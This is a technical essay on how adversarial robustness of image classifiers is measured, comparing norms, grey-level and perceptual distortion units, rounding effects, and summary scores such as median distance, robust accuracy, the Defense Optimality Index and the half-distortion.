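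Defences trained against the same norm can still rank differently depending on the norm used to score them. Among the twelve L∞-trained defences, C6 ranks first in L∞ but tenth in L2. Rankings can also change for a defence trained against several norms at once. C9, which was trained this way, is near the top in L0 and L1 but 15th in L∞.

The ranking is much more stable across norms on ImageNet, where all ten defences were trained against L∞. The rank correlations between L∞ and the other three norms lie between about 0.85 and 0.90, and the same three defences are in the top four in every norm. But defences that are almost equally robust in L∞ can differ widely in other norms. Defences I1 and I2 have robust accuracies of 45.3% and 46.1% at the usual L∞ budget, 4.8% and 25.6% at the usual L2 budget, and 8.1% and 36.1% at the usual L1 budget.

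### What sparse attacks add

RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for robust classifiers, covers only L2 and L∞, so sparse perturbations, which change few values, receive less attention. They are also harder to minimise. Their L0 size is the number of changed values, which stays the same when one of those values moves slightly further, so it gives a gradient-based attack no useful gradient.

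σ-zero, the attack that did best in L0 on AttackBench, replaces the count with a smooth approximation. As Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, describe it, each change δᵢ contributes δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001) to the total. A change of 0.5 counts as almost 1 and a change of 0.01 as about 0.09, so gradient descent can push small changes towards zero. The attack then sets every change below a threshold to exactly zero. It raises the threshold while the picture still fools the classifier and lowers it otherwise.

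The σ-zero attack needed to change a median of 11 of the 3,072 values on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ perturbations, and 32 on one trained against L1 perturbations. Older attacks gave larger figures for the L∞-trained network: 16 for the best of them, 26 for FMN and 90 for EAD. An L0 distance should therefore be reported with the name of the attack, because changing the attack can alter the figure more than changing the classifier.

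Gradient-based attacks may still miss many sparse perturbations. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results at a sparsity level of 10 for four classifiers of small colour pictures, all trained against L0 perturbations. On one of them, the best gradient-based attack left 56.8% of the pictures correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, left only 41.6%. Sparse-RS was also stronger on the other three, by 3 to 13 percentage points. This casts some doubt on C16's first place in L0, because Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks. But they used different ones, including σ-zero, so the size of the error could be quite different.

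L1 perturbations are often sparse too, but they need not be. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and capped how far any single value could move. They ran three attacks on six ordinary networks, 18 combinations in all, and looked for the tightest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its success. That cap was 32 grey levels or less in every combination, and 2 levels in two of them. At these caps, the median combination kept 97% of its success while its largest change to any single value shrank by 80%.

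Shirian and colleagues measure how widely a perturbation spreads by the ratio ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when exactly k values change, all by the same amount. On an ImageNet network, they compared perturbations of equal L1 size with and without a cap on the change to each value. The uncapped perturbations had a median ratio of 215 and a largest change of about 117 grey levels. With a cap of 4 levels, the median ratio rose to 1,770. A small L1 distance on an ordinary network therefore doesn't show that the network is especially sensitive to large, isolated changes, since a faint, widespread perturbation of the same L1 size often works as well.

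The results differed when Shirian and colleagues ran two of the attacks, APGD and SLIDE, on two networks trained against L∞. APGD did not keep 95% of its success under any of the caps on either network, while SLIDE kept it with a cap of 64 levels on one and 4 levels on the other. The APGD result fits C6's collapse in L1, because an attack may have to rely on a few large changes when a network resists small changes everywhere.

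The study also shows that L1 measurements can understate how easily a network is fooled. On one ImageNet network, APGD fooled 63.5% of the correctly classified pictures without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels. Every capped perturbation is also a valid uncapped one, so the true success rate without a cap is at least 78.75%. The uncapped attack failed to find some perturbations that existed. On another network, using five runs instead of one narrowed a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

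### Grey levels instead of raw L2

A distance also needs a unit. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *RoBIC*, a benchmark for ImageNet classifiers, measure the root mean square change per value on the 0-to-255 scale:

d = ‖altered image − original image‖₂ / √n.

If every value moves up or down by exactly two grey levels, d is 2.

They measure on the 0-to-255 scale because classifiers rescale their inputs in different ways. Many networks expect values from 0 to 1, but others expect −1 to 1 or −3 to 3. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale has a size of 1.0 on the −1-to-1 scale and 3.0 on the −3-to-3 scale. If an evaluator measures distances after the rescaling, one classifier can look six times as robust as another only because its inputs cover a wider range. Maho and colleagues call this a mistake that most papers made at the time. Measuring on the 0-to-1 scale before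 any rescaling avoids the mistake just as well, and Shirian and colleagues do this by treating the rescaling as part of the classifier.

Dividing by √n removes the effect of the number of values. Without the division, changing every value by two levels gives an L2 size seven times as high for a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture as for a CIFAR-10 picture (3.04 against 0.43). To convert an L2 budget ε from the 0-to-1 scale, multiply it by 255 and divide by √n:

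- for ImageNet at 224 × 224, 3.0 × 255 / 388 ≈ 1.97 grey levels;
- for CIFAR-10, 0.5 × 255 / 55.4 ≈ 2.30 grey levels.

The two standard L2 budgets allow nearly the same distortion per value even though they differ by a factor of six, and the CIFAR-10 budget allows slightly more.

An L1 or L∞ budget doesn't correspond to a single value of d, because d also depends on how the perturbation is spread over the image. The table gives the lowest and highest d for a perturbation that uses its whole budget.

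| Budget | Lowest d | Highest d |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1, 12 | 1.0 (spread evenly) | 15.9 (12 values from black to white) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 0.14 (one value) | 8 (every value) |
| ImageNet, L1, 40 | 0.07 (spread evenly) | 4.2 (40 values from black to white) |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 0.01 (one value) | 4 (every value) |

Engineers who work with images usually state distortion as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It is 20 log₁₀(255/d), which gives the conversion in RoBIC:

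PSNR = 48.13 − 20 log₁₀ d.

A higher PSNR means less distortion, and halving d adds about 6 decibels. A distortion of one grey level corresponds to 48.1 dB, the ImageNet L2 budget to 42.2 dB and the CIFAR-10 budget to 40.9 dB. The conversion only changes the unit, so ranking classifiers by the PSNR of their distances reverses their order.

However, equal distortion per value doesn't mean equal difficulty. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained separate networks on the same pictures at different resolutions and measured the mean square error, which is d² on the 0-to-1 scale. One type of network was adversarially trained to recognise vegetable seeds. Converted to grey levels, the distortion that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures fell from about 2.1 at 128 × 128 pixels to 1.2 at 400 ×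 400. Converted to plain L2 distance, the same distortion rose from about 1.8 to 3.2. At higher resolution, this type of network therefore looks weaker when scored in grey levels but stronger when scored by L2 distance.

Both units are valid. Plain L2 measures the total size of the change, and d measures the typical change to a value. When all the classifiers take pictures of the same size, the two differ by a constant factor, so they give the same ranking. The rankings can differ only when the picture sizes differ. In that case d is closer to what a viewer would notice, but a comparison across sizes still mixes the effect of the classifier with that of the resolution.

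### Rounding to whole grey levels

An 8-bit image file can only store whole grey levels, but most attacks treat pixel values as continuous. This matters a lot when distances are small. If a stored image has d = 0.1, its mean squared change is 0.01. Each changed value differs by at least one level and so adds at least 1 to the sum of squares, which means that at most 1% of the values can have changed. That is about 1,500 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour picture. A continuous perturbation can reach the same d by changing every value by 0.1 of a level, but saving that picture with ordinary rounding returns every value to its original level and removes the perturbation.

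Such small distances are typical of ordinary networks. In RoBIC, the white-box half-distortions of 14 of the 16 ImageNet networks lie between 0.08 and 0.19 grey levels. Maho and colleagues therefore insist that an adversarial image must be a real image with whole grey levels, because an attacker outside the laboratory cannot access the continuous values inside the model.

Carlini and Wagner had met the same problem in 2016. Their attack solves the continuous problem and then rounds each value to the nearest level. If the rounded picture no longer fools the network, the attack changes one value at a time by whole levels until it does. This never failed in their experiments, and they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

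Careful rounding can preserve a perturbation that ordinary rounding would remove, but it usually increases the distortion. Suppose 100 values each need to rise by 0.4 of a level and all have the same influence on the classifier. Rounding to the nearest level removes the whole perturbation. Raising only 40 of the values, each by a full level, has the same total effect as the original perturbation but increases d from 0.4 to 0.63.

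*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as an optimisation problem. For each value, it considers a few whole-number changes close to the unrounded one, in the simplest case only the next level down and the next up, and looks for a good combination. *DMS* (2024) instead uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. In RoBIC, white-box attacks round once at the end, while black-box attacks round after every iteration, because Maho and colleagues found this gave better results.

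Rounding can also shrink the differences between classifiers. If all values have equal influence, careful rounding turns a uniform change of 0.1 level into a d of 0.32 and a uniform change of 2.5 levels into 2.55, so the ratio between the two distances falls from 25 to 8. Rounding increases the distance less if a few values have much more influence than the rest, because the attack can concentrate on those. Still, anyone comparing two published scores should check whether both include rounding. Rounding matters less at the usual L∞ budgets, which are whole numbers of grey levels, because a change of exactly eight levels, for example, needs no rounding.

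### Does a small norm mean an invisible change?

The norm of a perturbation can be a poor guide to whether a viewer would notice it, although people often assume that a small norm means an invisible change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which is almost impossible to see but can be very large in every Lp norm. In an extreme case, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black, yet the pattern looks the same. Conversely, a perturbation with a small norm can be noticeable if it removes an important edge. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in an Lp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

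Göpfert and colleagues give a more basic reason. A norm assigns a perturbation the same size whatever picture it is added to, but people notice the same perturbation more easily in some pictures than in others. No norm can therefore capture the fact that faint noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in a bush.

Studies with human viewers support the objection. Sharif and colleagues made an early case against Lp norms with a behavioural study in 2018. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) points out that that study tested only L0, L2 and L∞, and extends the comparison to all pixel p-norms and several other measures. It cautions against using any of these measures to define a small change. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, half of them because other papers had done so. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues also state, in *Perceptual Evaluation of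 Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), that Lp norms do not correlate with human judgment. They published a database of viewers' ratings so that others could test alternatives.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks with the same L∞ budget of 16 grey levels. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because all the pictures were altered and the participants had to pick half of them, these percentages don't measure how often people notice a perturbation, but they do show that perturbations with the same L∞ budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

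The main alternative is a learned measure such as LPIPS, which feeds both pictures to a neural network and compares the network's activations. LPIPS is 0 for identical pictures and grows as they become less alike. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it as a substitute for the true perceptual distance, which nobody can compute efficiently. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS was 0.09 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Individual pictures varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.07 at 8/255.

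A norm can also overstate how much a harmless change matters. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 0.006 for saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. By this measure, the perturbations are about as noticeable as the crop. Yet a crop can move edges and so change individual values by far more than eight levels. Some of the perturbations were visible on close inspection.

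Maho and colleagues accept that a perceptual measure would be better than their d, but reject it as more complex and harder to interpret. They add that adversarial perturbations, like invisible watermarks, usually have a small amplitude and spread over the whole picture, and that measures based on L2 remain good indicators of quality in this case. This defence is reasonable for ordinary networks, whose white-box distances in RoBIC are well below one grey level, but weaker for robust ones. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their benchmark has a half-distortion of 2.56 grey levels for the white-box attack and 9.88 for the black-box attack. At 9.88 grey levels, or about 28 dB, the way the perturbation spreads may matter much more to a viewer.

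There is a stronger case that norms are easier to interpret than LPIPS. A d of 2 means a typical change of two grey levels, while an LPIPS of 0.067 means little until someone measures the LPIPS of a familiar operation, such as a two-pixel crop. Norms also have an exact formula for the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision. Most minimum-norm attacks depend on this formula, and LPIPS has no equivalent.

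Maho and colleagues may concede too much when they call perceptual measures better. The 2019 comparison with human viewers also cautioned against structural similarity, an older perceptual measure, and against distances based on neural networks. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that perturbations too small for people to notice can reverse which of two pictures a perceptual measure rates as closer to a third. A score based on LPIPS would therefore depend on a second neural network with its own weaknesses.

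## How do thousands of distances become one number?

An evaluator who has measured a minimal distance for every test image still has to choose how to summarise them. The ten invented images behind the earlier robustness curve have distances of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 3.0, where the two zeros belong to misclassified images. Four common summaries give these results:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
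|---|---|---|
| Mean over all images | 6.0 / 10 | 0.6 |
| Mean over correctly classified images | 6.0 / 8 | 0.75 |
| Median over all images | midpoint of 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 3 of 10 images | 30% |

Only two of the ten images have a distance above the mean, because the image at 3.0 accounts for half of the total distance. If its distance were 0.9, the mean would fall from 0.6 to 0.39 and the median would stay at 0.35.

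### The mean

Fawzi and colleagues used the average distance to compare what equally accurate classifiers have learned. In their example, every picture contains either one vertical or one horizontal line, and all the pixels in pictures with a vertical line are slightly brighter. A linear classifier can label every picture correctly by adding up the pixel values, without using the direction of the line. For pictures of 5 × 5 pixels with a brightness offset of 0.02 up or down, its average L2 distance is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, and a smaller offset would reduce it further. A classifier that depends on the direction of the line is much harder to fool, because the perturbation has to change that direction visibly. Fawzi and colleagues therefore take a larger average between classifiers of similar accuracy as a sign that the classifier has learned a stronger concept.

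Their average uses the original-prediction rule, so misclassified images do not count as zero. If the two misclassified images in the example were 0.2 and 0.4 away from the nearest boundary, the mean would be 0.66 instead of 0.6. This rule never gives a lower average than the true-label rule.

Worse, leaving out the misclassified images can reward a classifier for making more mistakes. Suppose the classifier also misclassified the image whose distance is 0.1. The mean over all images would fall slightly, from 0.6 to 0.59, but the mean over correctly classified images would rise from 0.75 to 0.84, because the image that dropped out had the smallest distance.

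Failed attacks also cause a problem for the mean, because they leave an image without a distance. The table shows what happens if the attack fails on the image whose distance is 3.0.

| Treatment of the failed attack | Mean over all images | Median over all images |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as infinite | infinite | 0.35 |
| Leave the image out | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Use the largest other distance, 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
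| True distance, 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Leaving out an image because it was too hard to attack makes the classifier look weaker. Assigning it the largest distance found for the other images, as Siedel and colleagues did, is better, but the mean is still a third below its true value. The median is correct under both treatments that keep the image in the upper half of the list.

### The median

The median became a robustness score in its own right in work on handwritten digits. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, compared six models in L0, L2 and L∞. They set the distance to zero for misclassified images and to infinity for failed attacks, then took the median over all images. They preferred the median because outliers have little effect on it and it does not require a budget.

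They also interpret the median as the perturbation size at which the model has 50% accuracy. In the ten-image example, robust accuracy is 50% from 0.3 to just under 0.4, and the median of 0.35 is the midpoint of that range. With thousands of images the range is usually tiny. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget and the median therefore come from the same curve of accuracy against budget, with the median being the budget at which accuracy is 50%.

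Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) used the same conventions in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* to test models that label a digit by its closest stored prototype. In their results for an ordinary network, the two readings agree. The network's median L2 distance was 1.5, and its accuracy at their chosen L2 budget, also 1.5, was 50%.

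An infinite median means that the attack failed on more than half of the images, which may be due more to the attack than to the model. Schott and colleagues tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained against L∞ perturbations. Its median L2 distance was infinite under the Fast Gradient Method, a simple attack that follows one gradient direction, but only 1.4 under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels.

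Evaluators who run several attacks should therefore keep the smallest distance for each image before they take the median. If attack A finds distances of 1, 4 and 4 for three images and attack B finds 4, 1 and 4, each attack has a median of 4. The smallest distances for the three images are 1, 1 and 4, and their median is 1. Schott et al. and Saralajew et al. both combine attacks this way.

The median resists outliers, but it can also hide changes in the upper half of the list. If the four largest distances in the example all shrank to 0.41, the median would still be 0.35, but robust accuracy at 0.5 would drop from 30% to zero.

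Clean accuracy also strongly affects the median. A model that misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images has a median of zero, however hard it is to fool on the rest. If clean accuracy is just above 50%, the median depends on the few correctly classified images that are easiest to fool. Schott and colleagues mention a preliminary version of their own model for CIFAR-10 with a test accuracy of only 54%. Its median distance would be the perturbation size that lowers its accuracy by just 4 percentage points, compared with 49 points for a model with 99% clean accuracy. The half-distortion avoids this by using half of each model's own clean accuracy as the threshold.

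### How often and how badly

A pair of numbers can separate two questions that a single average mixes together: how many images an attacker can fool, and how little it takes to fool them. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed such a pair. For a chosen threshold ε, the adversarial frequency is the share of images whose distance is at most ε,

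φ(ε) = P(d(x) ≤ ε),

and the adversarial severity is the average distance of those images alone,

μ(ε) = E[d(x) | d(x) ≤ ε].

A smaller μ is worse, because smaller perturbations are enough to change the network's output. Confusingly, Bastani and colleagues say that a network with a small μ has high severity.

They measured distances in L∞ and set ε at 20 grey levels. They excluded larger distances from the severity because they thought robustness beyond ε didn't matter. This also removes the outlier problem. With ε = 0.5, seven of the ten distances in the example are at or below the threshold, so the frequency is 70% and the severity is 1.5/7 ≈ 0.21. The image at 3.0 would not affect the severity even if its distance were 300.

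Under the true-label rule, the frequency is 100% minus robust accuracy at the same budget. Bastani and colleagues instead measured distances to a change of the predicted label. They considered frequency more important than severity, since a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time, and suggested using severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats this advice.

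It is worth following because severity can get worse when a classifier improves. If the image at 0.5 became harder to fool and its distance rose to 0.6, the frequency would fall from 70% to 60%. But the severity would fall from 0.21 to 0.17, which looks worse although no distance has shrunk. This happens because the improved image had the largest distance of the seven and is no longer included in the average.

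Severity also needs an attack that looks for small perturbations. Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, point out that severity doesn't work with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which moves pixel values up or down by a fixed amount, ε. Every adversarial image the method finds has an L∞ distance of exactly ε, so the severity is ε for every classifier.

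The term "adversarial severity" has changed meaning. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) defines it as the expected minimal distance over all inputs, with no threshold, and presents this independence from ε as its advantage. This is the ordinary mean, which for the ten images is 0.6 instead of 0.21, so a published severity is hard to interpret without its definition.

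### Accuracy at an agreed budget

RobustBench scores classifiers by their robust accuracy at one fixed budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, use the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, apply both to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and use the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet. They measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in this order:

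1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how little probability a network gives to the true label.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio, a loss based on the true label's lead over its rivals. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten changes the cross-entropy but leaves this loss the same.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, in a version that aims at particular wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack.

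Each attack runs only on the images where the previous attacks failed to fool the classifier, and an image counts as robust if all four fail. The final score uses only this yes-or-no result, even though FAB produces distances.

A common rule helps because researchers who test their own defences often choose attacks that are too weak. When Croce and colleagues retested published defences with AutoAttack, almost all the defences had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. The rule also takes the worst result for each image. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for averaging over attacks, which lets a classifier offset failure against a strong attack by resisting several weak ones.

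A fixed procedure works only for models on which its attacks are reliable, so RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices during classification, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but prefer that risk to including defences whose robustness they may drastically overestimate.

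AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible model. For one defence, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points after the white-box attacks had finished, a sign that the gradients were misleading. AutoAttack's final result was 18.5%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any other evaluation has found.

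A more basic complaint is that the budget is arbitrary. Scionis and colleagues make this complaint about current benchmarks in general, and Schott and colleagues warn that the threshold "can bias the results". Agarwal and colleagues object that accuracy under attack gives very little information about how much perturbation an attacker needs. Their own figures show how much accuracy depends on the budget. DenseNet-161, an ordinary ImageNet network, had a clean accuracy of 77.1%. Under the Fast Gradient Sign Method, its accuracy was 35.2% with a budget of about 0.3 grey levels and 15.2% with a budget of about 0.75. Both budgets are smaller than one grey level, which is a single step in an ordinary image file.

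The reply is that results are comparable only if everyone uses the same threat model, a description of what an attacker may do. A norm and a budget together define one. Croce and colleagues used budgets from the literature that were chosen so that no permitted perturbation should change the true label. They regard robustness within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient.

This reply justifies agreeing on a budget, but not the particular number. If the true label is safe at 8/255, it is also safe at smaller budgets such as 4/255. The choice matters because researchers train models for the budget that benchmarks use. Schott and colleagues note that the Madry network was optimised for an L∞ budget of 0.3 and loses its lead over one of their models at 0.35. A fixed budget is easier to defend when the application sets the limit, for example if a system can detect any larger change.

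Robust accuracy at one budget also can't separate classifiers that all score zero. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, three CIFAR-10 defences have a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the usual L∞ budget, but two of them have areas under the robustness curve about eight and ten times as large as the third's.

### The area under the curve is the mean

Taking the area under the whole robustness curve avoids the choice of a budget, but the result is the mean distance under another name. The proof needs only the definition of the curve. For N images with distances d₁ to d_N,

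ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ > ε],

where 1[dᵢ > ε] is 1 if image i survives the budget ε and 0 otherwise. For a single image, this quantity is 1 from ε = 0 up to dᵢ and 0 from then on. The area under it is a rectangle of height 1 and width dᵢ, so

∫₀^∞ 1[dᵢ > ε] dε = dᵢ.

Adding up the rectangles and dividing by N gives

∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ dᵢ,

which is the mean over all images, with misclassified images counted as zero. One can check this on the ten-image curve by adding up the areas under its steps: 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.60. The same proof applied to the margin curve, which uses the original predictions, gives the average of Fawzi and colleagues.

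The area is therefore just as sensitive to outliers as the mean. An evaluator can limit this effect by stopping at some budget E. The area up to E is the mean of the distances after every distance above E has been replaced by E. For E = 1 it is 0.4. It is also what the frequency and severity at E add up to:

area up to E = φ(E) · μ(E) + (1 − φ(E)) · E.

With E = 0.5, the seven images at or below the threshold contribute 0.15 and the other three also contribute 0.15, so the area is 0.30.

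Dividing the area by the length of the range gives an average robust accuracy. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) treats robustness as the performance one should expect if the size of the perturbation is random. If every budget from 0 to 3.0 is equally likely, the expected robust accuracy in the example is 0.6/3.0 = 20%. Using the area therefore means choosing to count a budget of 2.9 as much as a budget of 0.1, even if the larger one would turn the picture into something else.

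Two variants leave out parts of the area that have little practical value. The accuracy–robustness area counts only accuracy above chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. In the example it is 0.30, because the classifier does no better than chance from 0.9 onwards. McCoppin and colleagues count the area only while accuracy stays at or above a viability threshold, reasoning that nobody would use a classifier below it. With a threshold of 50%, the example scores 0.26. In both cases the hard image at 3.0 loses nearly all of its influence, because the long tail it adds to the curve no longer counts.

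The viability threshold should come from the application. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of a postal service whose handwriting reader stops paying for itself once its error rate exceeds 5%. As a default for C classes, they suggest an accuracy of 1/C + 0.5 √((1/C)(1 − 1/C)), which is 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. These defaults differ so much that a score for a ten-class problem is hard to compare with one for ImageNet.

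One can also divide the robustness curve by clean accuracy before taking the area, so that every classifier starts at 100%. For the ten images, this gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, the mean distance over correctly classified images. Normalising separates robustness from clean accuracy, but it again lets a classifier raise its score by misclassifying the images on which it is easiest to fool.

### The Defense Optimality Index

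In 2026 Scionis and colleagues used the area under the robustness curve to rank defences with the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they record the largest minimal distance among a pool of classifiers. The robustness curve for these distances is the defence frontier. A classifier's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

They compute both areas up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. No classifier has an image with a larger distance, because the frontier uses the largest distance for every image. Both areas are therefore complete, and each equals a mean distance:

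DOI(f) = (mean of d(x; f)) / (mean of the largest d(x; g) over all g in the pool).

Suppose a pool contains only two classifiers, A and B, and the test set has four images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 36% |
| Frontier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |

B is harder to fool on three of the four images, but A's DOI is more than twice B's because of the fourth. Every classifier in the pool has the same denominator, so the index ranks them in the same order as their mean distances and has the same weakness as the mean. Adding a classifier can raise the frontier and lower the others' percentages, but it can't change their order.

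The denominator shows how much room for improvement is left. The best CIFAR-10 defences score 87.7% in L∞, 82.0% in L2, 81.9% in L1 and 72.2% in L0. The frontier combines the strengths of different defences, so a score of 100% would require a defence to be at least as robust as all the others on every image, which even the best defence on average is not.

These percentages depend on the pool, the norm and the attacks, so they can't be compared across studies that use different pools. Scionis and colleagues have published their pool so that others can measure new defences against the same frontier. The DOI can also change because of the frontier alone. When they raised the attack budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, the L0 score of defence C9 rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. Since extra queries can't increase C9's measured distances, the frontier's mean distance must have shrunk by a larger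 proportion than C9's.

Scionis and colleagues recommend the DOI because it requires no reference budget, but they caution that an area does not show whether a defence is stronger against small or large perturbations. They advise anyone choosing between two defences to consider which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

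## What is the half-distortion, and why is the threshold set at half?

The half-distortion is the distortion at which a classifier has lost half of its original accuracy. Maho and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as the score of their RoBIC benchmark. Like the Defense Optimality Index, it needs no reference budget, but it depends on a single point of the robustness curve instead of the area under the curve.

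The half-distortion was designed for a benchmark with no parameters for the evaluator to choose. Most evaluations need a perturbation budget, and most attacks also need settings such as a step size or a number of iterations. Settings that work well against one network may work badly against another, making the second network look more robust than it is.

RoBIC therefore follows a "best effort" rule, which means tuning the attack separately for each image. One of RoBIC's four authors states the rule as a formula in a set of lecture slides: Furon (2024), in *Security of AI/ML*. Let A(x, f, φ) be the adversarial image that an attack A makes from the image x on the classifier f with the settings φ. Best effort uses

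φ* = argmin over φ of d(A(x, f, φ), x),

the settings that fool the classifier with the least distortion on that image. Suppose an attack has two possible step sizes. On three images, the small step finds distances of 0.1 and 0.2 for the first and third but fails on the second, while the large step finds 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. An evaluator who uses one step size throughout gets either a failure or three fairly large distances. Best effort gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

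The rule also makes different kinds of attack comparable. The budget is one of the settings of a fixed-budget attack, so tuning the attack for each image amounts to searching for the smallest budget that works. Furon can then directly compare the curve for an attack that minimises distortion, such as Carlini–Wagner, with the curve for projected gradient descent, which is designed only to succeed within its budget.

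Trying many settings on every image takes a lot of computation. Furon therefore wants an attack that almost always succeeds, produces little distortion, runs fast and has few settings or none. One candidate is Boundary Projection (BP), which he designed with three colleagues. BP first takes larger and larger gradient steps until the image crosses the decision boundary. It then stays near the boundary. While the image fools the classifier, BP reduces the distortion. Whenever the image returns to the correct side, BP pushes it across again at almost the same distortion. Its only setting is the number of iterations, and about 50 are enough for its best results.

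RoBIC's test set has 1,000 ImageNet images. White-box and black-box attacks produce separate scores. All the RoBIC half-distortions below are white-box scores, measured in grey levels.

### The definition, and its relation to the median

Write η(D) for robust accuracy at distortion D, so that η(0) is the clean accuracy. The half-distortion D½ is the solution of

η(D½) = η(0)/2.

The ten invented images have distances of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 3.0. The clean accuracy is 80%, so D½ is the distance at which the curve falls to 40%. That distance is 0.4, where the fourth of the eight correctly classified images becomes misclassified.

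A measured curve falls in steps, so it may skip the halfway value. If a classifier gets seven of ten images right, for example, its robust accuracy drops from 40% to 30% and never equals 35%. The natural convention is to take the smallest D at which η(D) is at most η(0)/2.

The half-distortion is a median, but only over the images that the classifier gets right. Under the true-label rule, an image has a distance above zero exactly when the classifier labels the original correctly. Dividing the curve by its starting value therefore gives

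η(D)/η(0) = P(d(x) > D | d(x) > 0),

the share of correctly classified images that survive the distortion D. D½ is the point where this share is one half, which is the definition of a median. In the example, the eight distances above zero have 0.4 and 0.5 in the middle. The usual median would be their midpoint, 0.45, while the half-distortion takes the lower of the two. With hundreds of images the difference is negligible.

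The median distance that Schott and colleagues used for handwritten digits solves η(D) = 1/2 instead, counting misclassified images as zeros. The two scores are the same for a perfectly accurate classifier. Otherwise the half-distortion is a higher percentile of all the distances, such as the 60th for a classifier with 80% accuracy and the 75th for one with 50%. This difference mattered little for Schott and colleagues because five of their six models, all but a nearest-neighbour baseline, had clean accuracies between 98.5% and 99.1%. Accuracy varies much more among ImageNet classifiers.

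### Should robustness be separate from accuracy?

Maho and colleagues present the half-distortion as a measure of robustness that is independent of accuracy. Adding ten more misclassified images to the example shows in what sense this is true. Clean accuracy falls from 80% to 40% and the whole curve becomes half as high, but it still reaches half of its starting value at 0.4, so D½ doesn't change. The median over all images, however, drops from 0.35 to zero.

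Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) give a principled reason to keep robustness separate from accuracy. Their first postulate in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* is that robustness is "orthogonal to accuracy", by which they mean that the two are different goals, not that one must come at the expense of the other. They think researchers disagree about whether robustness and accuracy conflict largely because they define robustness differently. Comparing accuracy with a robustness score that already includes it can't settle whether the two conflict.

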